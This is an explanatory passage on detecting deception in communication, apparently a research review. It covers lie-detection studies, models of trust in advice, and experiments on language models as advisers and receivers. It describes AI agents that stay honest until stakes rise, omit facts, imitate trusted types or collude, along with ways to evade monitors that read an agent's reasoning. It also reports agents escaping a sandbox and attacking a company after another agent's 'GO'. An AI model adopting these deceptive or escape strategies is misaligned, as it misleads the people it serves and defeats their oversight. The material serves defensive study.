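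Other students then watched the recordings and judged whether each speaker had lied:

| Experiment | What the judges saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, then the description with sound | 99% |
| 2 | Instructions only | 97% |
| 2 | Description only, with sound | 58% |
| 3 | Instructions only | 97% |
| 3 | Description only, silent | 51% |
| 3 | Instructions, then the silent description | 76% |

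The last row is the most surprising. Silent footage was useless by itself (51 percent accuracy), yet adding it to the instructions lowered judges' accuracy from 97 to 76 percent. A judge who relied on the instructions 55 percent of the time and on the footage otherwise would score about the same (0.55 × 97 + 0.45 × 51 ≈ 76).

The judges called 29 percent of the truthful speakers liars and believed 18 percent of the liars. If they had thought the speakers too principled to lie, they would have believed liars more often than they disbelieved truthful speakers. Bond and colleagues suggest that people find supposed signs of lying in someone's behaviour hard to ignore, even when they have better evidence.

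### What the judges already knew

The judges had two advantages that a pump buyer lacks, so their high scores support an incentive test less strongly than they appear to. Every speaker followed the incentive, so judges could safely assume that each one would. The judges also seem to have learned from the instructions whether the course was the speaker's favourite, because they reached 97 percent. Someone who knew only that claiming to dislike a course was the way out could predict the speaker's words but not whether they were true, and would be right half the time.

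The judges in the first experiment may not have needed to know the incentive. They could hear the instructor ask about a favourite course and then hear the speaker claim to dislike it, so they could notice the contradiction directly. They could not make this comparison with the sound off, which may be why the footage hurt their assessments only in the third experiment.

The judges who saw only the instructions had to predict what speakers would do, and they correctly expected almost all speakers to follow the incentive. People can evidently use a payoff to predict a lie when they already know the facts. A buyer has the harder task of using payoffs to work out the facts.

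We can estimate how well judges would do without these advantages. Suppose they know whether each speaker's incentives favor lying or honesty, but only half of the speakers with an incentive to lie do so, roughly the rate in laboratory games. A judge who expects everyone to follow their incentives will be right 75 percent of the time, but half of their accusations will be false.

If everyone follows their incentives but the judges don't know whether those incentives favor lying or telling the truth, the judges can only guess, like the company that heard Sally claim high ability. Bond and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of a murder defendant, who has a strong motive to deny the crime whether guilty or innocent.

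If the judge has neither advantage, a third of the claims that let a speaker leave are lies. The judge would then do best to believe everyone, and would be right 75 percent of the time but catch no liars.

The drop from 97 to 76 percent may carry over better, since both groups of judges had the same instructions and differed only in whether they saw the footage. But in three studies reported in *Does Biasing Nonverbal Information Deteriorate*, watching a video instead of reading a text did not lower the accuracy of participants who judged statements by how detailed they were. These participants also did better than those who had no such rule. The rule only partly protected them, though, when truth-tellers looked away and liars held their gaze.

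### Getting judges to use what they know

Incentives are one kind of context, meaning what a listener knows about the situation apart from how the speaker behaves. Blair, Levine and Shaw (2010) gave judges other kinds, such as what people normally do in the situation or a preliminary report on a crime, and these judges were significantly more accurate than judges without such context. Levine says in *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (Social Science Space, 2015) that useful context can raise accuracy to as much as 75 percent.

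However, judges don't always use the context they have. In one of the 2010 studies, information about what was normal did not improve accuracy. According to Bond and colleagues, the researchers had to motivate the judges, point out the relevant information and explain what it meant.

People can neglect base rates just as easily. Bond and colleagues describe an experiment by Schul and others in which judges learned beforehand, with evidence, that at most a third of the events they would see were deceptive. They could have been right at least 67 percent of the time by calling every event truthful. Instead, they looked for individual signs of deception and were right less than 60 percent of the time.

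Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, recommends ignoring both cues (behaviours that one can count or time) and demeanor (overall impressions such as confidence or friendliness). He advises interviewers to learn the facts of a case first, then ask whether what the person says fits those facts. An AI agent has no eye movements to watch, but it can easily sound confident and supply many details. If the supplier's agent says "last unit" and adds a shelf number, the buyer should trust the message more only if the buyer can check the shelf.

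### Weighing the sender's gain against its goodwill

Judges also need some idea of how much an incentive should change their minds. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, work this out for a sender who may care about the receiver as well as itself. Write u_R(a) for what the receiver gets from an action a, and u_S(a) for what the sender gets if the receiver takes it. The sender's goodwill λ runs from 0 for pure selfishness to 1 for pure altruism. The sender values the action at

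V(a) = λ · u_R(a) + (1 − λ) · u_S(a)

The sender then chooses a message by considering what a naive receiver would do after each one:

chance of sending m ∝ exp(β · sum over a of V(a) · π(a | m))

Here π(a | m) is the chance that a receiver who takes m at face value does a, and β measures how reliably the sender picks the message it prefers. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A vigilant receiver reasons backwards from the message with Bayes' rule:

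P(u_R | m) ∝ P(m | u_R, u_S, λ) · P(u_R) · P(u_S) · P(λ)

If the receiver already knows the sender's gain and goodwill, the last two factors drop out.

Suppose a site is equally likely to need a big pump or a small one, and the right pump is worth 1 to the buyer and the wrong one 0. An adviser earns a commission only on the big pump, and a naive buyer would follow any recommendation. Let β be 10, a value Oktar and colleagues use in their simulations, and let goodwill (λ) be 0.5 and the commission 1, both fairly high.

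If the small pump is right, the adviser values a sale of the small pump at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 and a sale of the big one at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. It is indifferent, so it recommends the big pump half the time. If the big pump is right, it almost always recommends it. A recommendation of the big pump is therefore correct with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or 67 percent. The same calculation gives the other entries in this table:

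| Adviser's goodwill | No commission | Commission worth 0.5 | Commission worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.2 | 88% | 53% | 50% |
| λ = 0.5 | 99% | 93% | 67% |
| λ = 0.8 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The same commission makes a fairly selfish adviser's recommendation worthless but hardly affects a benevolent adviser's recommendation. The figure of 88 percent reflects carelessness, because an adviser with little goodwill and no commission has little reason to get the answer right. In the earlier examples, the lying rate L came from experiments or inspections. This model predicts L from goodwill and gain, and L is 0.5 for the adviser in the worked example.

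*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) tested whether people reason this way by asking 626 Americans to rate recommendations for a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit-card version, the person recommending the card was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and earned a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. People trusted the advice less as the bonus grew, but the bonus mattered less when they thought the adviser cared about them. After the researchers fitted three parameters to the answers, the model's predictions correlated with average ratings at 0.94 to 0.99 (1 is perfect).

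But a much simpler rule, goodwill minus incentive, did about as well as the rational model, with each explaining about 32 percent of the variation in individual answers. A further experiment with 555 people tested the two against each other by having the adviser and the listener share the gain, for example by splitting the bonus equally. People trusted the advice more as the bonus grew, as the rational model predicts, whereas the subtraction rule predicts less trust. The researchers had explained the arrangement carefully and excluded 83 people who had not understood it, so people outside the experiment might not make this adjustment unprompted. The cards, houses and medicines were also hypothetical, so the experiments could measure how people discount advice but not how often they judge it correctly.

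### Language models in simple scenarios and real advertisements

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, gave similar tasks to language models. Their first game, adapted from *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* by Watson and Morgan, has two players estimate the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in an image. After guessing, the second player sees a number from the first player and may change their answer. The number is either deliberate advice or the first player's own answer, which the second player has secretly seen.

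Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved further towards an answer they had secretly observed than towards advice. They also responded to whether the players were cooperating or competing. But when Wu and colleagues asked them to reason step by step, the models became more trusting and moved much further than people did towards both the observed answers and the advice.

The next experiment used the recommendation scenarios. Wu and colleagues asked each model how much it trusted each adviser, how attractive each incentive was, and how good it thought the recommended option was. They then calculated how the third answer should follow from the first two under the rational model, and correlated the result with what the language model actually said:

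| Language models | Correlation with the rational model |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.3-70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 to 0.91 |
| o1, o3-mini (reasoning models) | 0.71 to 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 0.33 |
| Three small open models | 0.29 to 0.61 |

DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when the model itself received the recommendation and −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it. A test should therefore put the judge in the role it will have in practice.

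These scenarios state the adviser's relationship and gain in a few lines. For a more realistic test, Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names and asked three models the same three questions. The correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a sentence that told the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them to between 0.03 and 0.31, and the improvement was statistically significant in eight of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Even at 0.31, the rational model accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the language model's ratings.

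Long transcripts seem to be part of the problem. With the added sentence, the correlation was higher for the shortest quarter of transcripts than for the longest in ten of 12 comparisons, and close to zero for both in the other two. But the low correlations could have causes other than gullibility. A paid promotion always benefits the channel, so incentives probably varied less than between a bonus of $0 and one of $1,000, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation. The models may also have used relevant information that the rational model leaves out, such as how well the channel knew the product. Wu and colleagues did not compare the ratings with the products' real quality, so the experiment can't show whether the models were gullible.

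### When an agent has to act on advice

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on tasks with right and wrong answers. The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best deal among listings that included a scam, and choose a software patch that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 acted as an adviser that knew the answer and secretly tried either to help or to mislead them.

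The models solved 71 percent of the tasks without advice, 91 percent with helpful advice and 31 percent with harmful advice. A model that did well without advice could still do badly with harmful advice. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 75 percent of the web tasks without advice and none with harmful advice, although there were only four web tasks.

The models could usually tell good advice from bad when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the actions recommended by the harmful adviser at −0.47 on average, and those recommended by the helpful adviser at 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models were able to evaluate the advice but trusted advisers too readily. They give an example from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that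 it should not attack the company, but went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" on their shared message board.

Robinson and colleagues' remedy, which they call a vigilance harness, keeps the adviser's arguments away from the model that evaluates the action. One query extracts the recommended action from the advice. Another estimates the value v of that action without seeing the advice, and another chooses an action independently. The program starts with λ = 0.5 as its estimate of the adviser's helpfulness and updates it as follows:

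new λ = λ + 0.5 · |v| · (p − λ)

Here p is the probability that the adviser is helpful, which by Bayes' rule is (1 + v)/2 for the first piece of advice. If the two actions differ, the agent follows the adviser only if the new λ exceeds τ, the agent's own success rate at the task. Suppose τ is 0.7 and v is 0.6. Then p is 0.8 and the new λ is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.59, so the agent ignores the advice even though it thinks the adviser is probably helpful. With the same τ, it would follow a first recommendation only if v were above about 0.89.

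Robinson and colleagues compared the harness with a simple warning in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative:

| | Solved with harmful advice | Solved with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 31% | 91% |
| Warning in the prompt | 49% | 76% |
| Harness | 67% | 74% |
| Agent receives no advice | 71% | 71% |

The harness protects the agent much better than the warning does, but largely by making it ignore advisers. On these figures, an agent would do best with no safeguard if fewer than about a third of advisers were malicious, and best with no advice at all if more than about 40 percent were. The harness would be the best option only between those two levels, and with 24 tasks in total, chance could easily explain its small advantage there.

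Pump buyers can't use this approach to check a supplier's "last unit" claim, because they can't look into the warehouse the way these agents could examine the listings or the code. They need to know the supplier's payoffs and record instead. The experiment didn't test whether models can use that information, because the models weren't told what the adviser stood to gain.

### What to show the judge, and in what order

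Taken together, these experiments suggest giving the judge a short summary before any of the conversation. For "last unit", it could contain the following, in this order:

1. The claim by itself: "The supplier says it has one pump left."
2. The sender's gain, and whether the receiver shares it: "If you believe this, the supplier earns $20 more and you pay $20 more."
3. What such senders say in each case: "Suppliers with one pump always write this. About one in five suppliers with forty pumps write it too."
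4. The resulting probability: "In this market, about 64 of every 100 such messages are false."
5. Facts that bear on the claim, such as a recent stock count or an earlier message that contradicts it.

The second item should say who gains, because the same bonus can be a reason for doubt or for trust. The third prevents the murder-defendant mistake of treating a motive to say something as evidence that it is false. The fourth gives the judge a number already calculated, since people who know a base rate often fail to use it. If the sender is an AI agent, it is better to base this number on measured lying rates than on anyone's impression of the agent's goodwill.

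The judge should write down a probability after the fourth item and revise it only for facts in the fifth. With a language model, this can be done in separate queries, so that the query for the probability leaves out the sender's arguments.

The summary should leave out voice, video, expressions of confidence and details that nobody can check. It should keep the exact words of the claim, because "this is our last unit" and "this is the last unit on the shelf" need different checks. The rest of the wording may still contain useful evidence, as it did for CTRL-D, but analyzing it with a classifier whose error rates are known is safer than relying on a judge's impression.

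None of the experiments tested this display as a whole, but a platform could do so using old messages that it now knows to be true or false. It could give some judges the summary, others the full conversation and others both, then compare their precision and recall. The messages should include many from senders who stayed honest when lying would have benefited them. Otherwise, a judge who assumes that everyone follows the incentive would get a perfect score, as in the clock experiment.

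## How a deceptive sender can pass the test and what other evidence helps

A supplier's agent that expects buyers to compare its messages with its payoffs can adapt by telling the truth when little is at stake, misleading without saying anything false, or imitating a kind of sender that buyers trust. If it has a goal the buyer never considered, it can also pass the test without trying. The buyer can't detect any of this from the payoffs of a single message, and so needs other evidence.

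### Honesty now for a larger gain later

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a receiver who does not know whether the sender is a friend who shares its interests or an enemy who opposes them, and who can judge only by the sender's conduct. An enemy therefore has a reason to give accurate information for a while, then lie once the stakes are high compared with the future value of its reputation.

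Suppose an adviser helps a buyer choose a small pump in March and a large one in June. A hostile adviser gains $20 if the buyer follows false advice in March and $100 if the buyer follows it in June, and the buyer loses the same amounts. If the adviser lies in March, the buyer finds out in April and ignores the adviser from then on. Lying in March earns $20 in total, while telling the truth in March and lying in June earns $100 if the buyer still trusts the adviser. Over the whole relationship, the deception incentive in March is $20 − $100 = −$80. If the large purchase came first, the incentive would be $80 and the adviser would lie immediately.

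A test that considers one purchase at a time can go wrong in both months. In March it flags a true message because the adviser stands to gain $20. By June the adviser has a clean record, and a buyer who relies on that record lowers its estimate of the lying rate just when a lie becomes worth telling.

The value of a clean record depends on what share of advisers are hostile. Suppose the buyer can verify the June advice for $15, which is worthwhile if the chance of a lie exceeds 15 percent. If 10 percent of advisers are hostile, they all tell the truth in March, the buyer doesn't check in June, and each hostile adviser collects $100 by lying. The buyer couldn't use the March advice to identify them, because friendly advisers told the truth then too.

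If 20 percent of advisers are hostile and all of them are honest in March, the buyer learns nothing and checks in June, so the hostile advisers gain nothing by waiting. In equilibrium, about 29 percent of them lie in March and the rest wait. An adviser who was honest in March then has exactly a 15 percent chance of being hostile, which makes the buyer indifferent about checking in June. The buyer checks four times in five, so a hostile adviser who waits expects 0.2 × $100 = $20, the same as from lying in March. Honesty in March is now some evidence that an adviser isn't hostile, but it only lowers the chance of hostility from 20 to 15 percent.

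*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) tested whether punishment makes betrayal less profitable. The agents agreed on formal contracts about the next turn, such as not attacking each other, rather than conversing, and a program could detect at once whether an agent had broken one. Some agents broke a contract whenever their simulations showed that they would gain by doing so if the partner kept it. These agents won two or three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

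One kind of defender refused all further contracts with an agent that had broken one. Another kind, the Sanctioning Agent, also attacked the offender's prospects for the rest of the game by choosing the move with the highest value of

V_i − α · V_j

Here V_i is the defender's estimated chance of winning, V_j is the offender's, and α is 1. Suppose one move gives the defender a 20 percent chance and the offender 15 percent, while another gives them 18 and 8 percent. The first move scores 5 and the second scores 10, so the defender chooses the second, lowering its own chance by 2 percentage points to lower the offender's by 7. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, agents that broke contracts at every opportunity won less often than the agents that punished them.

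Kramár and colleagues then built a more patient opponent, the Learned Deviator. It keeps every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one exceeds one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate falls below another. Against six Sanctioning Agents, the best version kept 99.7 or 99.8 percent of its contracts, depending on the negotiation rules. Under one set of rules, it first broke a contract around turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. It won just over half of the games in which it broke a contract, even though it chose moments when its opponents were weak. Across all games, it won at most 1.7 percent more often than the Sanctioning Agents.

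Punishment removed nearly all of the profit from betrayal, but the few remaining betrayals came when they did the most damage. They would also be hard to detect, because if two promises in a thousand were false, only about 30 percent of the flags raised by a detector with CTRL-D's error rates would be correct. However, anyone with a good value function could estimate the immediate gain from betrayal and the threat of retaliation at each turn, and save the most demanding checks for turns when the gain is high and the threat is low. A pump buyer could likewise check more carefully when an order is much larger than any before it, or when a supplier is about to leave the market.

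Punishing a liar requires the punisher to give something up. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, so agents that kept learning might stop punishing. The lie also has to be discovered, and a buyer who never learns about the other thirty-nine pumps has no reason to punish anyone.

### True statements that mislead

A supplier can mislead a buyer with a true statement, such as "there is one pump left on this shelf", which gives a test no false claim to find. Vague messages are also hard to test, and most of the lies that CTRL-D missed contained no proposal whose payoff it could calculate. A buyer can still ask what the sender would have said if the facts were good.

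Suppose used pumps are equally likely to have one, two, three, four or five years of life left, and each year is worth $100. Every seller can show a free test certificate. If buyers paid the average of $300 for a pump without a certificate, sellers of four-year and five-year pumps would show theirs. The remaining pumps would then be worth $200 on average, so sellers of three-year pumps would show theirs too. Sellers of two-year pumps would follow for the same reason, leaving only sellers of one-year pumps silent. Economists call this unraveling. Buyers can then tell that a pump without a certificate has one year left, just as if they had seen its certificate.

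Now suppose half of all sellers have no certificate for innocent reasons, and buyers can't tell which ones. Sellers who have a certificate for a one-year or two-year pump hide it, and buyers pay about $257 for any pump offered without a certificate. Of every 70 silent sellers, 20 are hiding a bad result and the other 50 have no certificate. Silence is a reason to pay less, but a detector that treated every silent seller as deceptive would be wrong about 71 percent of them.

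Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, studied language models in this middle ground. The sender, for example a used-car seller, knew 12 or 24 facts and gained if the receiver overestimated some of them. The receiver had to estimate all the facts. Tools could check half of them, but the receiver could afford only a few checks. Each claim cost the sender something, and it paid a penalty if a check exposed a false one. The researchers then took one pair of models, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver, and changed what the receiver could verify:

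| Rules | What the receiver could verify | What the sender did | Receiver's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Nothing | Fabricated and exaggerated much more | Lowest |
| Partly verifiable talk | Some facts, within a budget | Mixed false claims with omissions | Middle |
| Disclosure | Every fact the sender mentioned | Fabricated little, but mentioned mainly favourable facts | Highest |

Verification led the sender to leave out information instead of making it up, but the receiver was still better off. This comparison used only one pair of models, so other pairs might respond differently.

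Omission was common in the main experiment too. As a sender, GPT-4.1 mini never fabricated or exaggerated, but weighted by importance, it left out 52 percent of the facts in the smaller settings and 60 percent in the larger ones. A detector for false claims would have found nothing wrong with its messages. The model may have left facts out to save the cost of claiming them rather than to hide them.

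Receivers did not always allow for what was missing. With 24 facts, every sender left out at least half by weight, yet three of the five models, as receivers, gave the missing facts roughly average values overall. That is right only if the omissions are innocent. Receivers can also misread an omission. In an example from Mahmud and colleagues, a hospital's agent reports a lab test and a diagnosis but leaves out the patient's risk factors. The insurer's agent notices the omission, wrongly takes it as a sign of severe illness, and assesses the claim too generously.

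The most persuasive models tended to be poor judges, so a platform should not choose its judge by how well a model negotiates.

The simplest way to counter selective truth is to ask a direct question. If the buyer asks, "Do you have any more of these pumps anywhere?", the supplier has to admit that it does, lie, or avoid answering. A lie is a definite claim that the incentive test can be applied to. Avoiding the question is more suspicious than not mentioning the other pumps in the first place, because the supplier obviously knows the answer and can't have overlooked the subject.

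Giving agents more information doesn't necessarily make them more honest. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, "disclosure" meant telling agents how much of a shared resource was left, not requiring them to reveal anything to one another. Each agent announced whether it would attack next turn and whom. Between 65 and 70 percent of these announcements were false, whether or not the agents had the extra information.

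The kind of falsehood did change. Agents more often bluffed by announcing an attack and then making none, and less often created diversions by announcing one target and attacking another. This happened whether the resource was scarce or plentiful, although there were only five runs in each condition. The study counts any mismatch between an announcement and the next action as a lie, so some of the lies it counted may have been changes of plan.

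Tracking only the overall rate would have hidden the effect of disclosure. Listeners need different precautions against bluffs and diversions, because a bluff leads its target to waste resources on defence, while a diversion leaves the real target unprepared. A platform that changes what its agents know should therefore measure each kind of false statement again.

### Senders who reason further ahead than the receiver

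A receiver calculates what honest and deceptive senders would do, but a clever sender can do the same calculation and pick behaviour that the receiver will misinterpret. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to notice such a sender without working out its plan. An IPOMDP is a mathematical framework for agents that form beliefs about one another's beliefs, and ℵ (aleph) stands for the opponents that an agent's model leaves out.

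Their main example is a game of 12 rounds. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything that round. The receiver believes that the sender either makes random offers or is selfish in a simple way, starting low and raising its offers after refusals. The receiver therefore benefits from refusing a selfish sender's early offers. Refusing a random sender doesn't lead to better offers, so the receiver accepts whatever a random sender offers.

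A sender that can predict this reasoning pretends to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a selfish sender would almost never make, and then offers very little. Its first five offers might be 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A random sender picks each of the 11 possible offers equally often, so it produces this sequence with probability (1/11)⁵, the same as any other sequence of five offers. The low offers therefore never count against the theory that the sender is random, and the receiver keeps accepting them. In the simulations, such senders kept 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expected.

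Alon and colleagues add two checks, which the receiver applies to each type of sender it can imagine:

1. Is the pattern of behaviour typical of that type? The program simulates 200 sequences from the type and measures how far a standard file-compression program can shrink each one. Repetitive offers shrink more than random ones, so a long run of 0.1s stands out.
2. Is the receiver's total reward typical of that type? The five offers above add up to 0.9, while a random sender would offer 2.5 on average and would offer 0.9 or less in only about 1.2 percent of cases.

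The receiver permanently rules out any sender type that fails either check. Once no type remains, it concludes that the sender is outside its model and stops relying on its beliefs about the sender. In this game, it then refuses every offer. The receiver also loses by refusing, but a sender clever enough to predict the receiver can also predict the refusals, so the threat can deter it.

In the simulations, the deceivers knew how the checks worked. They varied their offers and paid more to stay within the limits for as long as it was worthwhile. With one group of settings, the method reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 percent. The best settings roughly doubled the receiver's earnings against the less greedy of two deceivers. Against the greedier one, nearly all settings left the receiver with less than it would have earned by accepting the low offers,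 because trade soon ended. The greedier deceiver also lost a good deal.

False alarms are a serious problem. With the strictest settings, the receiver almost always eventually rejected a sender that was truly random. Even with the loosest settings, the receiver's average earnings from such a sender fell from an expected 0.5 to about 0.4 per round. An honest mistake or a faulty model of ordinary senders can also set off the alarm, while a deceiver that imitates an ordinary sender closely enough will avoid it. A buyer would do better to investigate after an alarm than to stop trading.

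The idea also applies to a supplier whose stock figures are often wrong and who always blames careless bookkeeping. If careless errors favour the supplier half the time, the chance that ten in a row favour it is 1 in 1,024. If all ten do, the buyer can reject the excuse without knowing why the supplier is giving false figures.

### Hidden goals and a second sender

A buyer can calculate the wrong incentive because the sender's behaviour is usually consistent with more than one goal. A second informed sender can help even if the buyer has only a rough idea of either sender's goals.

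In the earlier example, the supplier wants an order of s + 0.12, where s is the right pump size. Suppose a maintenance contractor also knows s, but wants s − 0.12 because smaller pumps are less work. The buyer asks each of them separately and cancels the order if their figures differ. Both would rather have an order of s than a cancellation, so neither can gain by lying if each expects the other to tell the truth. They also have no reason to agree on a false figure, because any figure above s hurts the contractor and any figure below it hurts the supplier. The buyer can use this check without knowing the number 0.12, as long as it knows that one wants a pump larger than s, the other wants a smaller one, and both want the order to go ahead.

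Two suppliers that both want s + 0.12 would agree on that figure. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) found a similar contrast in a model where two experts speak in turn. Consulting both always helps if their biases are opposed and never helps if they lean the same way. Even opposed experts cannot reveal everything in a single round of advice, but they may if the first can reply to the second.

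Unsupported claims from opposing senders help the buyer only if the senders share some interest with the buyer. A rival supplier that gains whenever this one loses will write "they have plenty" however much stock there is, just as the supplier will write "last unit". The two will always contradict each other, so the buyer learns nothing from their disagreement. Such a rival is useful only if it can point to something the buyer can check, such as a public stock list.

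Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that two senders can generally reveal everything when the question has more than one dimension, however strong their biases. Suppose the buyer needs to know both the right size s and the right pressure p. One adviser earns more on large pumps and the other earns more on high-pressure pumps. If the buyer orders size a and pressure c, the first adviser's loss is

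(a − s − 0.12)² + (c − p)²

The buyer asks the first adviser only about pressure and the other only about size. The first adviser can't influence a, so it does best by telling the truth, which makes c equal p. This would still hold if its bias on size were ten times as large.

The arrangement fails if the advisers collude. If both tell the truth, each has a loss of 0.12² = 0.0144. If each overstates its answer by 0.06 for the other's benefit, each has a loss of 0.06² + 0.06² = 0.0072, and the buyer gets a pump that is wrong in both respects. But each adviser would gain by breaking this deal, since telling the truth while the other keeps lying would reduce its loss to 0.0036. Advisers who meet only once may therefore fail to collude. Agents that deal with each other every day, or that belong to the same company, have more ways to enforce such a deal.

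Collusion can also defeat a check that relies on senders with opposite biases, if one can pay the other. With squared losses measured in money, the pair does best together when the order exceeds s by the average of their biases. For biases of 0.12 and −0.12, the average is zero, so they have nothing to gain by colluding. If the supplier's bias is 0.20 and the contractor's is −0.04, the average is 0.08, and the supplier can pay the contractor enough to support a figure 0.08 above s and still come out ahead.

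A buyer should therefore choose senders with different owners, question them separately and look for payments between them. If the senders are AI agents, the buyer should probably also avoid using two copies of the same model, which might give the same false answer without communicating.

### Comparing an agent's reasoning with its messages

When the sender is an AI agent, there is sometimes more direct evidence of what it knew. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and whoever runs the model can compare this reasoning with the message. This can reveal that the sender left out something the buyer would never have thought to ask about.

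*Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a used-car sale. The seller agent knew the car's transmission was failing and was instructed to hide the fault. A small, separate monitor model read the seller's reasoning alongside each message and warned the buyer when it detected concealment. Buyers who received these warnings walked away more often in every pairing where the researchers could compare sales with and without the monitor. In one pairing, the share of sales that fell through rose from about 8 to 41 percent.

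The researchers judged 50 of 60 sampled warnings to be correct, for a precision of 83 percent. They did not examine the messages that received no warning, so the monitor's recall is unknown. Precision was only 65 percent for the smallest seller model, whose conversations were sometimes incoherent. The seller was also told to conceal the fault, so the experiment can't show how often sellers would conceal faults without being told to.

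Buyers running on the smallest model often accepted a bad deal even after a correct warning. Telling the seller about the monitor led to fewer sales, but the seller kept hiding the fault.

Such a monitor would also miss broken promises that the agent's reasoning never mentions, which were common in Shi and colleagues' experiment. A marketplace that runs both agents could therefore check the payoffs as well as the reasoning. A buyer usually can't see the reasoning of another company's agent and has to rely on the other sources in this table.

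| How deception gets past the test | Evidence that can expose it | When that evidence fails |
|---|---|---|
| The sender is honest until the stakes are high | Payoffs over the whole relationship, and extra checks when the gain jumps or punishment becomes weak | The buyer doesn't know which deal will be the last |
| The sender tells selective truths or speaks vaguely | Direct questions, and a comparison with what a sender with good news would have shown | Honest senders often lack proof too |
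| The sender imitates a type that the receiver trusts | Patterns or total losses that no known type would produce | The imitation is close, or ordinary senders vary a great deal |
| The receiver has misjudged the sender's goals | A second informed sender with an opposing bias | The two collude, or share no interest with the receiver |
| Two senders agree on a false answer | A physical check, or a source with no ties to either | Checking costs more than the lie |
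| The sender hides a fact that nobody asks about | The agent's private reasoning | The receiver can't see it, or it doesn't mention the fact |
| The sender breaks a promise that its reasoning never mentions | The payoffs from breaking it, and later the action itself | The payoff estimate is wrong, and the action comes too late to help |
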